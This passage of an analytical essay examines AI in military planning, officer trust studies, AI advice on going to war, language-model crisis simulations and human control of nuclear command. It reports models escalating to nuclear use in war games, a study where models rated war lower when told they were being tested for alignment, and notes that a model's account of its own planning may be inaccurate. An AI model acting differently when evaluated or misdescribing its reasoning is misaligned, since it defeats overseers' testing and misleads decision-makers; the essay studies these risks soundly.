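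Plan E does badly on both scores because both count launchers. But the government wanted an open strait, and escorts might achieve that with far less violence. Before the commander arrived, whoever wrote the scoring rule had already chosen to judge plans by launchers rather than by whether they would open the strait, perhaps without noticing.

Human staffs have always given commanders only a handful of plans too, and a tired staff may offer the one it prefers beside two that nobody would pick. Software could improve on this by drafting an escort plan that the staff had no time to write. However, a commander can ask human planners what they rejected and why, and may know their habits. A language model will also produce an answer to that question, but the answer may not accurately describe how it produced the three plans. If several headquarters use the same model, they may also all miss the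 same things.

A commander can regain some control by deciding how to score the plans and asking for options that differ in kind. In this example, it would be enough to ask for the best plan with fewer than 50 civilian deaths and the best plan that attacks nothing on land. The staff could also write one plan themselves before seeing the software's plans. But the commander must first suspect that something is missing, which is harder when all three plans look complete.

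Exercises with real staffs have mostly measured speed and the quality of the plans. After an Air Force experiment in 2025, Major General Robert Claude said that software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took around 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the software's options were viable. In a later round, the Air Force reported that 97 percent of the best software's options were viable, against 48 percent of the human teams'. Both exercises dealt with managing a battle, which is a narrower problem than planning a campaign. The results suggest that the best tools can write sound plans, and that officers may not always be the better judges of one. They don't show whether officers would catch the 3 percent of plans that were not viable. To test this, the organisers would have to plant flawed plans among the good ones and count how many the staff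 approved.

### When should an officer follow the machine?

Officers may accept bad advice from AI because of automation bias, or reject advice that is as good as or better than their own judgment because of algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates the second error with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment.

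For a question with two possible answers, the right amount of trust depends on how often each side is correct. Suppose the officer is right with probability *a* and the machine with probability *m*, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the chance that the machine is right is:

*m*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*m*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *m*)]

If an officer is right 77 percent of the time and a machine 90 percent, the machine is right in about 73 percent of their disagreements, and the officer should usually follow it. If the machine is right only half the time, it is right in 23 percent of its disagreements with the same officer, who should ignore it. An officer who is guessing should follow any machine that does better than chance. So a person who changes their answer on a machine's advice may be showing good sense, even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

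The formula is of little use to an officer who doesn't know *m*. Testers can estimate *m* for a program that recognises aircraft by showing it thousands of labelled pictures. But there are too few campaigns to test a program that drafts campaign plans this way, and nobody learns how the rejected plans would have gone.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The main experiments on this question have used a simple recognition task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms, people who knew a little tended to rely on them too much, and people who knew the most had better calibrated trust.

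Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Everyone had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and the time limit was ten or seven seconds.

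In each round, participants first gave their own answer. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as thoroughly tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. The researchers randomly assigned whether the advice was right or wrong.

The cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, and the public in 23 percent. Kahn and colleagues then looked at the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer. In the rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the public. These figures include rounds in which the advice was correct. In a regression limited to wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

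Cadets also paid more attention to how good the adviser was supposed to be. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether it was a person or a machine. The young civilians barely distinguished between well-tested advisers and those still in testing. The cadets' response is encouraging, because an officer should care more about an adviser's record than about whether it is a person or a machine.

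It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. Their regression gives little support to the part about AI, since participants' knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, received a small amount of course credit, and took part three years after the public, when ChatGPT was already famous. They also got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. Many of the civilians may have been guessing, in which case following the adviser was reasonable. The regression adjusts for practice scores and still finds a gap, so guessing probably doesn't explain all of it.

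### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues found algorithm aversion at nearly the same rate among cadets (44.4 percent of rounds) and the public (45.1 percent). They concluded that people were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

Those figures probably exaggerate aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted a round as aversion if the advice was right and the participant did not switch, but a participant whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch. The count appears to include such cases. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 rounds, and the analysis covers 516. If it had included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet, there should have been roughly half as many. Much of the apparent aversion may therefore be cadets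 agreeing with the advice.

Some of the real rejections were also wise, because the advice was right only half the time, regardless of what the instructions said about testing. A cadet who was right 77 percent of the time would have scored better by ignoring it altogether. Kahn and colleagues note that people who kept their answer may simply have been confident in it.

A 2026 study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* also found aversion, although automation bias was the expected result. Participants used a replica of a targeting system, which is closer to work in a headquarters than a quiz about wing tips is. But their mistakes could not kill anyone, and nobody was waiting for the next target.

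The aircraft experiment may also understate over-trust, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, and people tend to defend what they have already said. The analyst with the ship's manifest seems to have asked the chatbot what the cargo was. Someone in that position has no first answer to defend and will often find it easier to pass on the machine's. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, where people miss something because the machine didn't flag it, as when a commander never thinks of plan D.

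### What war-college officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges. They are much more senior than cadets, who have not yet commanded anyone. Most of his sample had decades of service, and future generals and admirals will come from this group.

In his 2023 article, Lushenko divides AI-enabled warfare into four types, according to the level of the decisions and who oversees them:

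| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions | Centaur warfare | Minotaur warfare |
| Strategic decisions | Mosaic warfare | Singleton warfare |

The centaur, with a human head on a horse's body, stands for people directing machines in battle. The minotaur, with a bull's head on a man's body, stands for machines directing people. In mosaic warfare, people stay in charge while algorithms help leaders with strategy, for example by predicting what the enemy will do. In singleton warfare, which Lushenko also calls the "AI general", the machine has great freedom to shape the war.

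Lushenko randomly gave each officer a scenario for one of the four types, or a baseline scenario that specified neither the level nor the overseer. The officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five. Trust was 18.8 percent lower than the baseline for singleton warfare and 10.5 percent lower for mosaic warfare. Human oversight therefore seemed to reduce the officers' distrust of AI in strategy without removing it. Lushenko used a convenience sample, so the figures may not hold for American officers in general.

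The officers supported minotaur warfare more than the other types, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept it because the Army and Navy are building their plans around faster targeting. If so, distrust offers limited protection. A staff officer who doubts a program but has orders to use it, and 60 seconds to review each output, will probably approve much the same outputs as a colleague who trusts it.

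### Trust in full autonomy and mixed control

Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports a second survey of officers at the same colleges in the same month. It was a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented products whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can work out how much each feature affects the ratings. Each officer rated nine military technologies that differed in nine features, including platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated the technology. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

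Officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 for technology under mixed control, where a human and the machine share the work. On the original five-point scale, those averages are about 3.4 and 3.7. Officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under mixed control, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Precision affected trust about as much as autonomy did, with trust rising from 0.59 at moderate precision to 0.70 at maximum precision.

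Risk to civilians affected trust much more than autonomy did. Trust fell to 0.47 for the technologies that put the most civilians at risk. In the regression, the highest risk lowered trust by 0.31, while full autonomy lowered it by 0.09. Autonomy mattered more when the technology carried out strikes. The officers also trusted AI more under American or international regulation than under none. Officers who judge tools this way need to know what harm the tools cause, but a headquarters often learns that late or not at all.

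The results are only indirect evidence about strategic decision-making, although Lushenko presents them as evidence on that subject. The scenario asked officers to imagine that the US Army had started using a new technology with AI in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. The technology might be on the ground, in the air or in space, and might carry out strikes or relay communications. The scenario did not describe a program that advised a president to escalate or a general to open a second front, so it did not test how far officers would trust one.

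Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and invites anyone who disagrees to rerun the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. His 2023 article gives some reason to disagree, since officers' trust in that survey depended on the level of the decision. He acknowledges that a survey can't reproduce the fear and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Both surveys come from the same colleges in October 2023, so their findings aren't independent. When they answered, most of the officers couldn't have worked with anything like today's models.

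### When officers trust too much and too little

In the experiments, people mostly kept their own answers, and senior officers say they are wary of AI. This seems to conflict with the incident at sea, when an armed team nearly boarded a ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

The conflict is smaller than it looks because the situations differ. People seem most likely to under-trust a machine when they have already formed a view, can see the evidence and know that a machine is contradicting them. The cadets and the crew of the Vincennes were in that position. People are more likely to over-trust a machine when they see its answer before forming a view, cannot see the evidence and are given an answer that looks like ordinary staff work. Officers who read draft plans and intelligence reports are usually in this second position. The same commander may therefore reject a sound warning that contradicts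 their own plan and accept a false report on a subject they know nothing about.

Officers can become worse at catching an AI tool's errors when the tool is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who found that people made more automation-bias errors with tools that were consistently very accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 good summaries in a row has little reason to check the next one. More accurate software also gives officers less practice at spotting mistakes. It may still be worth having. If a program's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent while its users' detection rate falls from 80 percent to 40 percent, the share of all outputs that are wrong and go unnoticed drops from 2 percent to 0.6 percent.

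This evidence does not show how well a commander and staff can judge an AI-written campaign plan. The behavioural experiments with officers or cadets tested object recognition, a task with a right answer. The surveys of senior officers recorded what they say they trust, which may differ from what they do.

### Which remedies work?

Explanations, the most obvious remedy, can increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025) for the view that this can happen when explanations are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. A fluent explanation of why the cargo must be nuclear would probably have made the false report more convincing. An explanation is more useful if it gives the reader something to check, such as the line of the manifest the claim depends on.

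There is better evidence for making people think before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with simple explanations, but they liked the designs less. The participants were 199 members of the public choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Officers may react differently, and headquarters staff in a hurry may be tempted to switch off a feature that slows them down.

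Training looks promising but unproven. The cadets did better than the public, but people are not assigned to West Point at random, so training may not explain the difference. A stronger test would be to train half of a group of officers from the same units with software that sometimes gives wrong answers, then compare how many errors each half catches several months later. Kahn and colleagues would like the experiments repeated with mid-career officers, other services and non-commissioned officers, who may have very different habits.

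Neither Kahn and colleagues nor Lushenko tested independent sources or dissenting reviewers, although both safeguards would address the weakness in the ship case. A second analyst could have identified the cargo from the original manifest without seeing the chatbot's conclusion. To make sure this happens, a headquarters could require any report leading to the use of force to state which parts AI produced and that a person has compared them with the original evidence. This might take an hour, and there is usually time for that before boarding a merchant ship, though not when a missile is in the air.

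A dissenting reviewer's job is to argue that a report is wrong or that a plan has left something out. For the coastal campaign, the reviewer might have to produce one option that the software didn't offer, which could bring plan D or E to the commander's attention. The role can become a formality if the commander never changes a decision because of it. It is also of little use if the reviewer puts the objections to the same chatbot with the same data, because the chatbot may repeat its mistake or make a new one. A headquarters could easily test the arrangement in its next exercise by planting a false report and seeing whether the reviewer stops it.

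## What does oversight require when AI advises on going to war?

Before the regional headquarters could plan its campaign, a government had to decide that attacks on merchant ships justified a war. AI could affect such a decision in two ways. Machines acting in automated self-defence could return fire and start the fighting before any leader has considered whether to go to war. Software could also advise leaders, giving them predictions and recommendations while they still have time to choose.

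The distinction comes from Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, the introduction to a collection of 14 articles on AI and the resort to force. The collection came out of a project that Toni Erskine led at the Australian National University from 2022 to 2025, with funding from Australia's Department of Defence. An earlier collection appeared in 2024, and that year Erskine and Miller's *AI and the Decision to Go to War* called direct AI influence on such decisions inevitable. Erskine and Miller still call it inevitable in 2026, but also acknowledge that it remains speculative. So far AI mostly contributes indirectly, by helping agencies collect and analyse intelligence. They expect its role to grow because AI has spread through medicine, aviation and the courts, because states want to match their rivals, and because AI companies now sell to defence ministries. These are good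 reasons to think governments will buy such tools, but they don't show how much leaders will rely on them.

Erskine and Miller organise the risks into four "complications":

1. Machines displace human judgment. States interpret one another's behaviour on the assumption that people with human fears and restraint are behind it, and deterrence may fail if that is no longer true.
2. People defer to the software and lose the skill to decide without it.
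3. Nobody can fully explain what the software produced, so a state may be unable to justify its war to its citizens or to other states.
4. The software changes the organisation around it, including who reports to whom and which steps people review.

### When machines respond first

Suppose two rival navies patrol the strait with uncrewed boats before the war. The first programs its boats to answer any attack with 1.5 times the force they received. The second wants to calm things down, so its boats answer with 0.8 times the force. Each full exchange multiplies the violence by 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. If every response takes 30 seconds, an exchange takes a minute. The fighting is then about six times as intense after ten minutes and 38 times as intense after twenty, which may be how long ministers need to gather.

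Real boats would run out of ammunition first. The second navy faces an escalating battle despite its cautious setting because growth depends on the product of both settings, and each government knows only its own. Speed alone doesn't cause escalation. If the first navy had chosen 1.2, the product would be 0.96 and the fighting would fade, however fast the boats reacted. Speed matters because it leaves people no time to notice the trend and stop it.

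Ashley Deeks, a law professor who contributed to both collections, describes three ways in which an autonomous system could start a war by mistake. Its developers may have trained it badly, another state may have poisoned its data, or it may interact with a rival's system in a way nobody intended. In one of her scenarios, an autonomous underwater vehicle can't recognize a warning shot. Deeks also cautions that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error, in a brief for the project's policy report (Erskine, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*).

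The risk that automated systems will start or widen a war is hypothetical, and Erskine and Miller cite no case of it. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that an automated defence can misidentify an aircraft, but the victims were on the same side and had no reason to shoot back. The evidence is therefore better for an initial mistake than for a chain of retaliation after it. Uncrewed forces could also make restraint easier, since a government can more easily tolerate losing a boat with nobody on board. The government could cap the total force its boats may use before a person must renew their authority, although an enemy that learned of the cap could exploit it.

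### Why war decisions are hard to learn from

Leaders have time to check software that only advises them, but they have few past decisions to test it on. If a country made 20 serious decisions about war in a century, and a program given the records recommended the right course in 15 of them, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. The test would barely distinguish the program from a coin toss. If the program is a language model, its training data probably also includes how those wars ended, in which case even this result overstates its accuracy.

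Nobody can be sure which 15 answers were right, either. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) compares advice on war with secret codes. When a code fails, the enemy reads the messages and acts on them, as the United States did with Japan's messages before the battle of Midway in 1942. But if a government strikes first because software classified troop movements as preparations for an invasion, nobody can find out whether the invasion would have come.

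Adding other countries' wars would provide more data, but the cases may be too different to compare. Renic (2026) points out in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that there is no universal scale of success. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A program could give a different probability for each. Tables of tanks and aircraft also omit some of what decides wars, such as morale, will and luck.

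Adversaries make past data even less reliable. If a program has learned that armies move field hospitals towards a border before they invade, an enemy who suspects this can hide the hospitals, or move them there as a bluff. Testing the program on last year's crises would not reveal the problem.

Secrecy keeps away most of the outside critics who, in other fields, might make up for some of these weaknesses. Deeks calls this a "double black box", in which software that is hard to understand operates inside a government that outsiders can't observe. The few people with clearance to examine the advice may include the officials who bought the system.

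### Renic on moral and political wisdom

Renic's larger worry is that even accurate predictions could lead leaders to ask the wrong questions. NATO's victory over the Gaddafi regime in Libya in 2011 was never in doubt, and good software would presumably have predicted it, but that prediction would not have covered the country's political collapse afterwards. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead and underestimated how long the other side would keep fighting. Renic argues that leaders instead need a "tragic sensibility", which means accepting that foresight is limited, that uncertainty is permanent and that some injustices can't be put right by force.

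He thinks AI is likely to weaken this disposition by making war look like an engineering problem. It could also encourage action bias, the tendency to prefer acting to waiting. A screen showing five strike options might make waiting look like a failure to decide. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, similarly expects decision-support tools to change the thresholds of warfare.

This argument rests mainly on history and analogy. Leaders can reduce a war to numbers without AI, as officials did when they counted bodies in Vietnam. A minister could also use AI to ask what Libya might look like five years after a victory. Whether AI narrows the discussion probably depends on what leaders ask it, and nobody has studied this in a real cabinet.

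### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't test models on real decisions about war, so they use invented scenarios. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national decision-makers and found that all of them tended to escalate, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found the same year that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar risks in 12 newer models.

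In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions. Deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75 percent of those with a time limit.

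The game's rules explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and enough territory won the game, so conceding usually meant losing territory. Three players reached all-out nuclear war, but in two of those cases a rule simulating accidents had escalated GPT-5.2's move beyond what it chose. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without.

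*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead. The team, from CSIS and the Pentagon contractor Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

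The models' answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines, but the researchers had no correct answers or human responses to compare the models' answers with.

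The language a model is prompted in or reasons in can also affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory over a defenceless opponent. The instructions included the leadership's expectation of winning but did not mention civilians. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to do all its reasoning in English, it launched in 93 percent of runs, compared with 37 percent when the prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

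GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, and its results differ enormously:

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Games with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | One move, with victory guaranteed by a launch | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |

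A share of games isn't directly comparable to a share of answers, but a ministry that relied on one of these tests could judge the same model cautious or reckless, depending on which one it used. AI companies have since released newer models, so the exact rates matter less than how easily they changed.

An official evaluation could also mislead a ministry because a model may look more restrained when its prompt indicates a test than it will be in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, varying five factors such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. The average rating was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's rating dropped. The models also weighted the factors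 differently, mainly by giving less weight to the chance of success and public support.

The ordinary ratings are troubling for a legal reason that Chupilkin does not discuss. The war's stated aim was to force another government to change its policy, and the prompt mentioned neither self-defence nor the Security Council. A competent legal adviser would have objected before asking about the chance of success, yet that chance had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models. The experiment required the models to give a number, so it can't show whether they would have objected in a conversation.

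*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple user interventions changed how escalatory the models' output was, and concludes that fears of an inherent danger are exaggerated. It also notes that escalation is sometimes the right choice. But if users can easily make a model more cautious, an aide who wants a bolder recommendation can probably make it less cautious.

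The main objection to all these experiments is that no leaders took part. A cabinet might ignore a model that recommends a nuclear threat, but the recommendation could also make the threat seem like a normal option, even if nobody adopts it. Researchers could test this by running a crisis exercise with former ministers and officials, giving half of the groups an AI adviser, and comparing their decisions. Until someone does, the experiments show how models answer under particular conditions but provide little evidence about whether AI makes war more likely.

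### Cabinets and legislatures

Many democracies divide the power to go to war, so a leader has to persuade others first. The US Constitution, for example, gives Congress the power to declare war, and a 1973 law requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Automated self-defence could leave the cabinet and the legislature deciding whether to continue a war that has already begun. They would find it harder to refuse at that point, because the enemy would be shooting and people might have died.

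Political control over automated defences therefore has to come earlier. In the strait, ministers would need to approve the boats' settings and a cap on their total force before the first patrol, and a legislative committee could review both in secret. Legislators would have to decide whether they accept the wars that these settings might start. Deeks recommends that senior leaders give clear instructions on whether domestic law allows them to delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and under what standards.

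When AI only advises on going to war, the same people still hold the formal power to decide, but they may know less about what they are approving. Suppose that software estimates a 70 percent chance of reopening a strait within a month. Ministers hear the figure from an intelligence chief, and the legislature hears that "our assessment" is favourable. They may never learn that software produced the estimate, or that it assumes the enemy has 300 missiles. The intelligence agency may be unable to investigate further because, as Sarah Logan notes, agencies can't easily examine the data behind models they buy from companies.

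Erskine identifies two ways in which such a figure could weaken restraint. Leaders may feel that the software shares responsibility for the decision, and a single number may hide disagreement about whether the war is permissible. According to her report, responsibility stays with political and military leaders and the relevant executive and legislative bodies. That principle is correct, but a legislature can't exercise its share of responsibility without information. At a minimum, a committee with security clearance would need to know which parts of the case for war came from software and what assumptions it relied on.

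Osonde Osoba, who also wrote for the project, raises the opposite concern, that slow procedures for governing AI could weaken deterrence by delaying a state's response. This objection is serious when missiles are in the air, but much weaker when a government is deciding whether to go to war to reopen a strait, which it would normally consider for days or weeks.

### The case for using AI

Leaders have often made bad decisions about war without AI. Renic, who is sceptical of the technology, lists wars that began out of revenge, fear or frustration, and notes that governments routinely overestimate how quickly they will win. Experts make mistakes too. In February 2022, Russian and Western analysts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

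Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue in the project's policy report that AI could help leaders recognise when an opponent is acting out of fear, and when their own actions have contributed to that fear. They illustrate this with thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet officials. The philosopher Karina Vold expects benefits from software that narrows options, helps people picture a situation and compensates for tiredness. Like the warnings about escalation, these proposals are plausible but have little direct evidence behind them.

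Payne's games give some support to both sides. In the open-ended games, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move missed by an average of only 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000. But in games with deadlines, models did not predict GPT-5.2's sudden nuclear escalation because they relied on its record of restraint. Gemini wrote that a series of empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted a milder move. A good average score can therefore hide failures on the few turns that decide a war.

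AI seems more useful for adding ideas to a discussion than for settling it. If a program suggests that the enemy is moving troops because it fears an attack, officials can look for evidence and drop the idea if they find none. They can't check an estimated 70 percent chance of victory in the same way.

### Who fits the software to the decision?

Somebody has to decide which of these uses a government's system encourages. Müller and colleagues call these people integrators. They include project managers, lawyers and interface designers who connect a system's developers with the politicians and officers who use it. In the strait example, they might decide whether the 70 percent appears with a range, whether a dissenting analyst's view appears beside it, and whether the program declines questions it has no basis for answering.

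Müller and colleagues use the Signal affair of 2025 to show what happens without integrators. Senior American officials discussed forthcoming strikes in Yemen in a Signal group chat, and one of them accidentally added a journalist because his phone had stored the wrong number. The encryption worked, but an integrator would have asked beforehand whether a public app on an ordinary phone was suitable for planning an attack. An integrator who can only advise might not have stopped a cabinet from using the app, so the role also needs the authority to refuse.

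The project's other recommendations sometimes conflict. Jenny Davis, a sociologist, wants governments to prohibit automation of the resort to force and to keep subject experts as well as technicians among the core decision-makers. Deeks would allow machines to replace humans only where the machines are more accurate. Her test works for recognising an incoming missile, but nobody can measure accuracy in judging whether a war is worth fighting, so Davis's prohibition is the better rule for that decision.

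Deeks also wants Australia and its closest intelligence partners to test how their AI systems interact, including as adversaries. These tests could reveal combinations like the 1.5 and 0.8 in the strait, but only among partners, because a rival won't hand over its software. Other contributors therefore recommend that nuclear-armed rivals hold talks about dangers, red lines and the exchange of information. Rival navies could hold similar talks and agree, for example, that uncrewed boats will withdraw after a first exchange of fire.

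Several proposals for overseeing AI advice would deliberately slow decisions. Renic wants governments to preserve time for legal, political and moral argument, and to use exercises to find the point at which people can no longer think for themselves or overrule the system. Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor of public policy, would give staff the standing task of challenging AI-assisted intelligence. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body that advises decision-makers and includes experts in law, ethics and technology and members of civil society. This body could include some of the critics whom secrecy keeps out, if its members have clearance, see the AI's advice before the decision and can take their objections directly to the cabinet.

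## What does a human decision secure in nuclear command?

A government deciding whether to fight over a strait would normally have days or weeks, but a president who hears that nuclear missiles are in the air may have about ten minutes. That is too little time to consult an oversight body or hold a vote in the legislature. Several nuclear-armed states have responded to worries about AI by promising to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. The value of such a promise depends on which steps it covers, because most of the work that shapes a launch decision happens before the decision itself.

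### From a satellite to a launch order

Specialists call the machinery behind these decisions nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Its American version is the best documented, and in outline it works like this:

1. **Warning.** Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within about a minute. Ground radars can confirm the launch only after the missile rises above their horizon, several minutes later. Computers have long turned both kinds of signal into tracks on a screen.
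2. **Assessment.** Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, compare the sensors with one another and with other intelligence, and say how confident they are that the attack is real.
3. **Conference.** Officers connect the president with senior commanders and advisers, who describe the attack and the possible responses. Staff wrote those responses in advance.
4. **Decision.** The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree.
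5. **Order.** The president proves their identity with a code, and a command centre sends a short encrypted message. Crews check that it is genuine and launch. Machines carry the message, but people have to act on it.

American policy rules out AI at the fourth step and requires human action at the fifth. It leaves more room for AI in the first three steps and in the planning that goes on for years beforehand. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning had become integral to its mission by helping it interpret vast streams of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes this statement and a previous commander's hope in 2024 that AI would help integrate conventional and nuclear forces. Neither commander specified which tasks the software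 performs. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, worries that speed could weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as decisions. Kimball adds that some advocates also want AI to help commanders and the president select options.

### What the president sees, and for how long

The time for a decision is whatever the other steps leave over, if the president wants to launch land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them:

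Time to decide = flight time − time to detect, assess and brief − time to send and carry out the order

Suppose that detecting an attack, assessing it and briefing the president take ten minutes, and that sending the order and getting the missiles clear take eight. The president would then have 12 minutes to decide if the incoming missile flies for 30 minutes, but no time if it is fired from a submarine 15 minutes away, because even an immediate order would get the president's own missiles clear three minutes too late.

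If software cut the first ten minutes to five, the president would have 17 minutes in the first case and two in the second. AI could therefore lengthen the time for thought if the government gave the saved minutes to the president. It could also shorten that time, as critics usually warn, if the government came to expect a faster answer. Software can write a briefing faster, but it can't make a missile rise above the radar's horizon any sooner. If the five minutes are saved by not waiting for the radars, the president gets more time to consider a less reliable warning.

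False alarms show why the second sensor matters. In November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack after data from a training exercise entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. A program that merged all the feeds into one picture would make the screen easier to read, but officers could not make this check unless they could still see each feed separately.

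The program's accuracy would also be hard to establish. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, an analysis from a Singapore research institute, notes that there is little data for training such a system or judging its output, and that one that does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so a program's estimate of a 94 percent chance that one is under way would rest on simulated attacks.

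Software could also narrow the president's options, as it did for the commander who saw only plans A, B and C. If the software that ranks the options gives heavy weight to speed, the president might never see the option of waiting. It matters who or what draws up the list, partly because language models escalated in simulated crises.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

The main commitments cover different parts of the chain:

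| Commitment | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the United States, Britain and France (2022) | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Political promise, restated in October 2025 |
| Understanding between Biden and Xi (2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmation by two leaders, not a treaty |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out a president's decision | Statement of policy in an enacted law |
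| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 (2025) | NC3 systems as a whole | Not binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it |

The 2022 statement is the broadest promise that any nuclear power has made. The word "informing" extends it to warning and assessment as well as the launch. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of the same year used nearly the same formula for American policy, with a human "in the loop". But the promise applies only to "critical" actions, and the three governments have not published a list of them. Confirming that an attack is real is surely critical. It is less clear whether the promise covers a filter that discards satellite signals it classifies as sunlight, or a program that shortens an intelligence report for the briefing. The statement also sets no minimum for what a human must do, so an officer with five seconds to confirm a program's assessment might satisfy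 it.

When Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that decision, so a government could automate warning, assessment and the drafting of options, present the president with one recommendation and a countdown, and still comply with it.

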